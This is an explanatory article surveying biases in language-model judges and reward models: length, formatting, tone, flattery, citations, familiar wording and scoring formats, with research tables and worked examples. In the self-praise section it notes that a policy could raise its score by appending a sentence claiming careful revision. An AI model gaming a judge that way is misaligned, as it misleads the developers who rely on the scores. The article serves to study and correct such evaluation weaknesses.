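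Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the problem, because the edited text is a new input. A judge that gives 7 and 8 similar probabilities can switch from one to the other after any change in wording. The developer can check for this with a third version that paraphrases the original at the same length. If the paraphrase's scores move as much as the padded version's, the cause is the rewriting and not the length.

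Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the same edits in pairwise comparisons and pointwise scoring. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write a wordier version of the answer the judge had rated lower. Averaged over four open-weight judges, the preference flipped to the edited answer in 35.2% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9.25% of cases with pointwise scores from 1 to 7 (8% to 12% for individual judges). A length bias measured in pairwise comparisons may therefore be much larger than the same model's bias in pointwise scoring.

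Tripathi and colleagues' definition of prolixity includes more complex vocabulary as well as more words, so length may not account for all the flips. Their test also can't detect a penalty for length, because they edited only the answer that had already lost, and that answer would lose again if a judge penalized long answers. Measuring the change in score for every edited answer would reveal a penalty as well as a reward.

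### When the edit changes more than length

Adding a transition can improve an answer, and shortening can damage one by removing a qualification or leaving a "this" with nothing to refer to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how much such side effects can matter for trained reward models, which output a pointwise score directly instead of writing a judgement in words.

In one experiment, researchers took film reviews that started with a vowel and misspelled some of the words. GPT-4o then rewrote the reviews to start with a consonant, which should make no difference to the reward. But it also corrected the spelling, and in one example the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing only those two versions would suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

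The solution in *RATE* is to rewrite the answer twice. When GPT-4o changed the review back to start with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions had correct spelling, so the comparison between them showed that the first letter had no effect. To measure length in this way, one shortens a long answer, lengthens the result again, and calculates

length effect = average of [score(shortened, then lengthened) − score(shortened)]

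For answers that start out short, the order of the two rewrites is reversed.

Reber and colleagues applied this to several leading reward models and found length effects much smaller than the simple difference in average reward between long and short answers. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. The method also showed that a reward model designed to reduce length bias improved on an earlier model by less than it first appeared.

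The double rewrite works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit. That is plausible for spelling but doubtful for length. If GPT-4o removes a fact while shortening an answer, it can't reliably restore it when lengthening the answer again, and may add padding instead. The direction of an edit seems to matter in general. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated each direct rewrite's quality separately on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 9.38 when the rewrite added an attribute and 7.97 when it removed one. A more guided rewriting method nearly closed the gap, with averages of 9.60 and 9.32.

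Mathematics problems make it easier to check whether an edited answer is still correct, because the final answer is either right or wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five trained reward models on school mathematics, also with pointwise scores. The researchers took correct solutions averaging 171 words and had Llama 3.1 8B expand them to an average of 477. They then measured how often each version outscored an incorrect solution of ordinary length. If a reward model had no length bias, both versions would do so equally often.

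All five models had a length bias, but not in the same direction. The oldest did no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length, but chose the correct solution much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. A small model wrote the padding, so clumsy phrasing may explain part of the penalty, though it is a poor reason to prefer a wrong solution in mathematics.

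### Differences between judge families

*Judging the Judges* found in pairwise comparisons that prompted judges also differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. The test used 50 pairs, each with a base answer and an expanded version that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer text, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length.

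| Judge | Bias, minimal prompt | Bias, step-by-step analysis | Bias, analysis with rubric in both orders | Chose complete over truncated answer, minimal prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

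With the minimal prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. The truncated pairs are weak evidence that Llama and the Gemini models recognise completeness, because a judge that only counted words would also choose the complete answer. They are stronger evidence for Claude, which leaned towards the shorter text when the extra length was padding but chose the complete answer in every truncated pair.

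The differences at the lower end of the table are small. With 50 pairs, Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter text six more times than the longer one, and GPT-4o's −0.04 means a difference of two. If the judges declared few ties, the standard error is about 0.14, so neither score is distinguishable from zero.

Changing the prompt also turned both negative scores positive, so describing a model's length bias makes little sense without naming the prompt. For a similar reason, Wei and colleagues define a judge as a model combined with a prompt template.

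Of the 50 expansions, 16 came out shorter than the base answer. *Judging the Judges* kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in those cases a vote for the longer text was a vote for the base answer. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The safest conclusion is that neither the size nor the direction of a length bias generalizes from one judge to another.

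### Is length a bias or a sign of information?

The evidence for information comes largely from pairwise experiments in which Hu and colleagues varied desirability and information mass separately. They measured information mass by conditional entropy, which reflects how much an answer contains that can't be predicted from the question. Repeating text lengthens an answer without adding information in this sense.

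To test desirability, they kept the entropy roughly constant and asked GPT-4 for answers that were, for example, biased, illogical or toxic. These answers lost to ordinary ones, while logical answers won more often.

The losses of the answers copied three times are weaker evidence against a length bias than they seem, because a penalty for the obvious repetition could outweigh a real reward for length. Subtler padding is a harder test of the judges, and in Zheng and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, adding rephrased list items led two of the three judges to prefer the longer answers.

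Hu and colleagues also wrote a short prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, the prompt raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%, with GPT-4 also acting as the judge. Either the prompt made the answers much more useful, or the judge scored detail too highly.

One of their examples points to the second explanation. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model wrote more than 500 words. GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter one, but the human rater preferred the shorter one. GPT-4 and the human rater agreed when the competing answers were similar in length, and one of the corrections in a later section is based on this idea.

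In other cases people share the judge's preference. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages, and three people and GPT-4 judged every pair. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. The preference weakened once the gap exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that many of the longest answers contained gibberish.

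People and GPT-4 may agree because the longer answers were better, or because both used length as a shortcut. The weaker preference at the largest gaps fits the first explanation somewhat better, since a preference based only on length should grow stronger as the gap widens. But this inference depends on the suspicion about gibberish, which Watts and colleagues didn't test.

The effect of length also depends on the task. Saito and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 preferred short summaries when rating faithfulness and coverage, though the preference was strong only in pointwise grading. A preference for brevity is easier to justify in a summary than in a travel blog post.

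Both sides of the dispute can be right about the same judge, because an answer can contain more information than its reader wants. A developer can test the effects of repetition and added information separately. For the ice question, one edit would repeat the short answer's explanation in other words, and another would add the fact about the open lattice. If the repetition raises the score, the judge has a length bias, whoever the reader is. If the added fact raises the score, the judge is wrong only if the grading instructions call for an answer without such detail.

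## Measuring the effect of formatting, tone and familiar wording

Padding is one way to change an answer without changing its content. The ice answer could also be written as a bulleted list under a heading, in a chatty tone, or with "undoubtedly" in front. A developer who doesn't know which of these edits affect a judge can test many of them at once.

### Comparing versions with repeat runs

The developer writes several versions of one answer with the same content and different presentation, and has the judge grade each version k times. Subtracting the leftover noise from the variance of the version averages gives the effect of presentation, in the same way as it gave B, the variance between answers:

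presentation variance = variance of the version averages − W/k

W is again the noise variance. Suppose the judge gives these scores to four versions of the short ice answer:

| Version | Four scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sentence | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 7.50 |
| List under a heading | 8, 9, 8, 9 | 8.50 |
| Confident tone | 8, 8, 7, 8 | 7.75 |
| Chatty tone | 7, 6, 7, 7 | 6.75 |

The noise variance is 0.29 and the variance of the averages is 0.52, so the presentation variance is 0.45, about 1.5 times the noise variance. Changing the version moves this answer's score somewhat more than rerunning the judge does.

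Grading each version only once requires fewer judge calls, but the variance between those scores also includes the noise. In the example it would be about 0.74, or 2.5 times the noise variance. This ratio would be about 1 for a judge that ignored presentation, so the developer has to subtract 1 from it to get the effect of presentation.

The presentation of the judge's own prompt, such as the range of the scale and the order of the criteria, must stay fixed during the test.

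### A test on travel plans

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, ran the single-grading form of this test on travel plans for groups whose members want different things. They started with 60 plans of low, medium or high quality, for two, three, five or eight travellers. Each plan had 55 rewritten versions, five for each of 11 kinds of edit, such as paraphrasing or discussing the travellers in a different order. A program made some of the edits, and a language model made the others from a structured record of the plan's facts. Three judges graded every version once and the original five times, on a scale from 1 to 10 at temperature 0. These are the results for the better plans with eight travellers:

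| Judge | Plan quality | Variance between repeats | Variance between versions | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Medium | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.87 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | High | 0.19 | 0.46 | 2.43 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Medium | 0 | 1.67 | infinite |
| Gemini-3-Flash | High | 0 | 1.46 | infinite |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Medium | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | High | 0.49 | 1.22 | 2.49 |

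Gemini gave the original plan the same score on every repeat, so the denominator of its ratio is zero and the ratio is infinite. Its sensitivity to presentation is similar to DeepSeek's. On the medium plans, the standard deviation between versions was 1.3 points for Gemini and 1.1 for DeepSeek. When the repeat variance is close to zero, the variance between versions is a better measure of this sensitivity than the ratio.

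Some of Gemini's 1.67 may also come from uncertainty that doesn't show up between repeats at temperature 0 but that any small edit can reveal. Running the whole test at the temperature used in practice would properly separate this uncertainty from the effect of the particular edit.

For all medium and high plans with eight travellers, Zheng, Yang and colleagues report a pooled ratio of 2.64 and conclude that presentation causes 2.6 times as much variation as the judge's own randomness. But the ratio includes the noise of a single grading, and subtracting 1 to remove it leaves 1.6. Gemini's zeros also raise the pooled ratio. The Qwen and DeepSeek rows alone average about 1.5, so for those two judges presentation added roughly half as much variance as noise did. The individual ratios are imprecise because each rests on five plans, and a few of DeepSeek's fall below 1.

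Scores varied more with some kinds of edit than others. With eight travellers, the variance averaged 0.34 between repeats and 0.52 between versions that differed only in spacing, bullet style and emphasis. It was 0.68 when the edit converted the plan between prose, lists and tables, 0.84 for paraphrases, and 0.93 when the edit rewrote the explanation of a trade-off to put the effect before the cause. In one case, changing only which traveller came first raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

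Zheng, Yang and colleagues assume that a human evaluator would score all the versions alike. That is doubtful for some edits, since moving the evidence about a neglected traveller to the end of a plan could make the plan harder to use. A two-point difference in score is much harder to justify when the edit changes the order of the travellers.

### Headings and lists

A variance measures how much presentation affects scores, but not which style the judge favours. To find the favoured style, the developer applies one kind of edit to many answers and averages the change in score, as in the edit test for length.

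*Judging the Judges* measured the effect of formatting in pairwise comparisons. Each pair presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings, lists and bold text. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting had a larger effect than length for all of these judges except Llama.

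Markdown can make a text easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. With 30 pairs, 57% can't be distinguished from an even split, but the gap between 57% and 97% is too large to be chance.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. They used a language model to add a stylistic feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one, then discarded pairs in which the edits seemed to have changed which answer was better. The table gives the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the edits.

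| Judge | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | Agreement or flattery | Cited authority | Specific-looking detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 45.4 | 62.5 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 28.2 | 45.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
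| Kimi K2 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Claude's bias toward formatting was the largest of the 12 biases in the test. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically for judging, did worse than the general-purpose models on almost every cue. The test also covered seven trained reward models, which score each answer separately, and formatting reversed 20% to 50% of their correct verdicts. This is the most direct evidence here that a preference for formatting also affects pointwise scores.

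When editing isn't practical, a developer can count formatting elements in existing answers and add the counts to a regression. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of human votes on French chatbot answers, used simple search patterns to count headings, list items, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji.

### Confident, flattering and emotional tone

In the same test, confidence and flattery misled the four stronger judges in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, far less often than they misled GPT-3.5 Turbo. The smallest figures in the table need some caution, because the measure also counts verdicts that would have changed on a plain rerun.

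*JudgeProfile* (2026) found that judges' choices were more strongly associated with an answer's assertiveness (0.149) than with its formatting (0.112) or verbosity (0.087). An association can't show bias, since a model that knows the answer may also write more assertively.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested more recent judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and did subtract sampling noise. If an edit changes 26 of 100 pairwise verdicts and resending the original prompt changes 10, they count only the extra 16.

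These judges hardly reacted to the order of the answers, and all five models from 2026 penalized padding. But rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone swayed them at least as much as it swayed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The original answers in this part of the test were both correct and differed mainly in clarity, so a rewrite that made the better one less clear could legitimately change the verdict. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which would fit that explanation. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human ratings of the rewritten answers could settle whether it is right.

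### An answer's praise of itself

Adding a sentence at the end of an answer avoids this problem, because the answer itself doesn't change. Xu and colleagues added a claim that the response had been "carefully revised and professionally refined", and had judges score each response from 1 to 10 on its own. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, this raised the average score on all nine benchmarks, by 0.41 to 1.15 points. It was the only one of their seven favourable cues that clearly did so.

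Even a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered Llama's scores by almost half a point on average, and a note that 87% had found it unhelpful lowered them by about 1.6 points. The stronger judges reacted less. Averaged over five of the favourable cues, the score gain was 0.24 points for Llama and 0.02 for GPT-4.1.

With a judge like Llama, a policy can easily raise its score by adding the dozen-word sentence about careful revision. A later section describes what happened when researchers deliberately built such biases into a reward.

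### Citations and specific detail

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, inserting a plausible academic citation changed Llama's pointwise scores by an average of only 0.02 points, raising them slightly on some benchmarks and lowering them slightly on others. In the pairwise test by Zhou and colleagues, citations and invented precision (such as writing 0.110 for 0.11) also had little effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, but DeepSeek-R1 reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

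Newer judges may instead penalise answers for having citations. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to either the better or the worse answer, and found that the 2026 judges were less likely to choose the better answer when it had one. They measured the same effect in typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The median accuracy of these models was 66% without citations, 41% with a citation on the better answer and 81% with one on the worse. If the test had put citations only on worse answers, this bias would have looked like good judgement.

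This distrust may not be a bias, because the experiment used invented citations. One attributed a comment about a young bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela, and a careful human grader would mark that down too. The experiment would need real citations to show whether the judges penalize answers simply for citing sources.

### Wording that the judge finds probable

A judge may also favour text that resembles what it would have written itself. Perplexity measures this resemblance. If a model assigns the probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens, given the tokens before it, then

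perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ ]

A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step. Familiarity bias is a judge's tendency to favor low-perplexity text more than its quality justifies.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, looked for it in summaries of news articles that both GPT-4 and human experts had rated. They calculated perplexity with a related model, GPT-3, and averaged it over all the summaries with the same rating:

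| Rating | Coherence, GPT-4 | Coherence, experts | Fluency, GPT-4 | Fluency, experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.45 | 7.71 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.92 | 6.96 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.48 | 6.96 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.01 | 6.39 |

Good writing is often predictable, so perplexity should fall somewhat as ratings rise. For coherence, it fell by 2.8 between GPT-4's ratings of 2 and 5, but by only 0.4 between the experts' ratings of 2 and 5. For fluency, the two declines were about equal, so the evidence of bias depends on the criterion. GPT-4 also gave higher coherence ratings to summaries of predictable articles, while the experts didn't.

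This is correlational evidence about a 2023 model. Later research has mostly studied familiarity through self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, which usually have low perplexity for that judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity. The self-preference ratio, which is 1 for a judge with no self-preference, was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on HealthBench. Familiarity therefore can't fully explain self-preference, at least for code.

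Calculating perplexity requires token probabilities, which many hosted judges don't provide. With an open-weight judge, a developer can follow *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) by putting the question to the judge, replacing its reply with the answer under test, and calculating that answer's perplexity. Having the judge score paraphrases with the same content but different perplexity would then test the effect of familiar wording better than correlating perplexity with scores.

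### Grammar against facts

An early experiment compared how much style and factual accuracy affected the judgments of people and models. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, including with factual errors and in the English of a language learner. Crowd workers, experts and two models then compared the answers in pairs. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

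| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Experts rated correct answers in broken English far above fluent answers with major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Both models rated the fluent, incorrect answers higher. Crowd workers barely distinguished between the two kinds of answer, so agreement with them would have been a poor test of a judge. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, which makes their ratings less certain.

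Zhou and colleagues distinguish a judgement bias from a judgement error, in which the judge fails to notice a mistake. GPT-4 wasn't only missing mistakes here. Wu and Aji read its explanations and found that it sometimes noticed major errors in an answer and still preferred it to the short correct one. They proposed rating accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which made GPT-4 better at judging factual accuracy but didn't significantly help the crowd workers.

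### When style is part of quality

If a user asks for a table comparing the densities of ice, water and steam, an answer in prose fails part of the task, and a judge that gives it a lower score isn't biased. The versions compared in a test of presentation bias must therefore suit the request equally well.

A rubric can make the distinction explicit. For this request, it could give 6 points for the correct densities and 2 for a table with one row per substance, and state that other formatting, tone and citations earn nothing. A well-formatted table with the wrong densities would then get at most 2 of the 8 points. *HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, separates format from content in a similar way and uses a program to check whether the headings have the right form and hierarchy. *Gavel* (2026), which evaluates legal summaries, rates layout and citation style on separate scales and describes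 what each score from 1 to 5 means.

The other criteria then need to be scored without regard to style. The completeness prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) instructs the judge to disregard accuracy, style and coherence. Such instructions don't always work. The 2026 judges that penalized padding did so despite being told to ignore length.

Fixed criteria can also make scores less sensitive to presentation, depending on the form of the criteria. When Zheng, Yang and colleagues had Gemini score the eight-traveller plans on five criteria with fixed weights, the variance between versions fell from 1.57 to 0.82. A checklist of yes-or-no criteria raised the variance to 2.22, probably because a change in wording could flip an answer from no to yes and add that criterion's full weight to the score.

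## Choosing a scoring format that reduces noise and ties

Judges that give integer scores tend to put most answers near the top of the scale, and two answers that both get an 8 can't be ranked. Developers can reduce these ties, and some of the noise in the scores, by changing how the judge reports its score.

### How often integer scores tie

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open-weight judges score answers to 5,000 prompts. Each prompt came with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges scored every answer ten times at temperature 0.7. The most stable judges gave an answer its most common score in only 70% to 80% of runs, and the least stable in 40% to 50%.

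The scores were also high for almost everything. On a scale of 1 to 10, some of the judges gave the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8. Girrbach and colleagues report accuracy in a strict version, which requires the preferred answer to score higher, and a tolerant version, which also counts ties as correct. The difference between the two is the share of ties:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tied | Rejected answer higher |
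| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale produced fewer ties, but it broke them only slightly more accurately than chance. Averaged over the 12 judges, the share of pairs in the right order rose by 9.4 percentage points and the share in the wrong order by 8.2. Llama 3 70B did better than that, while InternLM gained nothing, so a longer scale helps only if the judge can tell which of two otherwise tied answers is better.

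### Four scores from one distribution

A judge's token probabilities contain more information than the integer it prints. Suppose a judge that scores from 1 to 10 without writing any reasoning assigns these probabilities to two of the ice answers:

| Answer | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lattice | 10% | 45% | 35% | 10% |
| Short | 20% | 60% | 15% | 5% |

The developer can sample one integer, take the likeliest integer (the mode), average several samples, or calculate the probability-weighted mean. If p(s) is the probability of the token for score s, then

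weighted mean = Σ s × p(s) / Σ p(s)

where both sums run over the scores on the scale. These are the results for the lattice answer at temperature 1:

| Format | Score | Standard deviation over repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sampled integer | 7 in 45% of runs, otherwise 6, 8 or 9 | 0.80 |
| Likeliest integer | 7 | 0 |
| Average of four samples | 7.5 if the samples are 7, 8, 7 and 8 | 0.40 |
| Weighted mean | 7.45 | 0 |

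The zeros ignore the small numerical differences between runs on a busy server.

The most likely integer score is 7 for both answers, so using that score produces a tie. The short answer's weighted mean is 7.05, which is 0.4 points below the lattice answer's. If the judge samples one integer for each answer, they tie 35% of the time and the short answer scores higher 19% of the time. Averaging more samples brings the score closer to the weighted mean, but it takes about 65 gradings of the lattice answer to reduce the standard deviation of the average to 0.1.

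Dividing by Σ p(s) matters when the judge might begin with something other than a score. If 10% of the probability went to the word "The", the undivided sum for the lattice answer would be 6.7. When most of the probability goes to other words, even the divided score means little, so the developer should check Σ p(s) first. Ending the scale at 9 avoids a separate problem with 10, which some models write as two tokens. A program that reads only the first token would count a perfect score as a 1.

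Many hosted judges don't provide token probabilities. In *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, GPT-4o provided them for only the 20 most likely tokens, and Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models tested didn't provide them at all. Twenty tokens are enough for a scale of 1 to 9, but the limit can cut off part of the distribution on a 100-point scale.

The same approach works for a yes-or-no criterion, where the score is p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this score as its baseline because sampled verdicts produce many ties and discard most of the ranking information. The score is less useful when most values are close to 0 or 1, as they were in tests by Girrbach and colleagues. In those tests, it correlated less well with reference ratings than scores on a 10-point scale did.

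### Does the weighted mean rank answers better?

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean with the mode for four judges on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. These cases include pairwise formats, but the advantage was larger in pointwise scoring, where the mean won 33 of 40. The table shows pointwise accuracy on RewardBench with scores from 1 to 9, counting a tie as half correct:

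| Judge | Mode, reasoning first | Mean, reasoning first | Mode, score only | Mean, score only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Ties explain nearly all of the mean's gain over the mode. When Llama gave only a score, the mode tied in 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 69% of those. A tie gets 50% credit, so the mean gains 19 points on 35% of the pairs, or 6.7 points overall. The actual gain was 7.1 points. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 points, against an actual gain of 4.0.

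A 99-point scale still left many ties when the mode was used as the score. The share of tied pairs fell from 35% to 24% for Llama but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o, perhaps because the judge gave the same few numbers repeatedly. Rounding the weighted mean to the nearest point on that scale left only 3% of GPT-4o's pairs tied, so a developer who needs integers can still get most of the weighted mean's benefit.

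Girrbach and colleagues found similar but smaller gains on ten sets of paired answers. The weighted mean raised average accuracy from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1, a model trained for judging. When these judges rated single answers, it barely changed how well their scores correlated with reference ratings. Those ratings cover a wide range of quality, so a fraction of a point seldom matters.

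The method failed for two judges. Prometheus didn't follow the prompt and produced no usable scores. Qwen3 14B fell from 74% to 64%, and its ranking of 22 answers per prompt correlated at −0.15 with GPT-5-mini's. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, though splitting "10" into two tokens could also produce a negative correlation. A small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations reached 78% for Qwen3 14B and 73% for Prometheus, but it needs open weights and example pairs to train on.

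Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, calculated the weighted mean on a finer scale and compared it with the same judge's pairwise verdicts. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of conflicts between scores and verdicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Part of that drop comes from how conflicts are defined, because a tied score counts as one whenever the pairwise verdict picks a winner. Breaking those ties at random would remove about half of the conflicts they cause.

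*TrustJudge* describes a softmax, which turns a model's raw token scores (logits) into probabilities, but its printed formula applies the softmax to values that are already probabilities. Implementing the formula as printed would give the lattice answer 5.7 instead of 7.45, because every score on the scale would get substantial weight. The paper also suggests treating scores as tied when they differ by less than a small tolerance, which is sensible because a gap of 0.01 between two weighted means is rarely worth acting on.

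### Reasoning before the score

In the judgment-distribution study, asking for a brief explanation before the score reduced the mean's advantage over the mode. The mean beat the mode in 19 of 20 pointwise cases without the explanation and in 14 of 20 with it. Removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the mean and 1.4 for the mode.

Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to a narrower score distribution. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.82 points without an explanation and 0.31 with one. The explanation can still differ between runs, but the probabilities at the score token no longer reflect this uncertainty, so the developer has to average the scores from several complete gradings instead.

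This is weak evidence against reasoning in general. GPT-4o's mean fell by only 0.6 points when it explained itself first, and none of the four judges was a reasoning model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models, which can run with or without extended reasoning, in pairwise comparisons. For the 4B model, reasoning raised accuracy from 77% to 96% on RewardBench's reasoning tasks and from 60% to 79% on its difficult chat questions. Overall, it added about 10 points for less than twice the computation. Combining three verdicts without reasoning tripled the computation and added less than 2 points in any category.

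The two studies tested different things. Jayarao and colleagues compared printed verdicts, so their results don't show how a weighted mean without reasoning would have done. Reasoning is most likely to help when the judge has to work something out, such as a proof or a calculation. It also reduced, but did not eliminate, the 4B model's sensitivity to padding. When a rewrite lengthened the worse answer, 83.5% of verdicts stayed consistent with reasoning, compared with 73.9% without it.

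### Range, order and labels

The range of a scoring scale can affect how closely language-model judges agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They allowed fractions on every scale, which separates the effect of the range from the effect of the number of available scores. The models' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, although the best range differed between benchmarks.

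This is compatible with the finding that a 10-point scale produces fewer ties. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured absolute agreement, which falls if a judge is consistently too generous, but a constant offset doesn't change how the judge ranks answers. They also found that a judge's scores on different ranges agreed less well on open-ended tasks, even after rescaling, so halving a score out of 10 doesn't reliably give the score the judge would have given out of 5.

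Even the choice of numbers for five levels matters. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked judges to rate the coherence of news summaries on four versions of a five-point scale. These are the rank correlations with human ratings:

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

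On the 2–6 scale, Llama gave most summaries a 4, and a smaller Qwen model gave most of them a 2. Models in the same family tended to give the same scores most often.

The order and labels of the scores in the prompt also affect the results. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed the scoring prompt but not the answers, using five judges at temperature 0. Listing the five score descriptions from best to worst changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores and up to 46% of Qwen3 8B's. Replacing the digits with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores. These figures overstate the effect of the new format, because the judges wrote feedback before each score and the study didn't subtract the changes that a plain rerun would cause.

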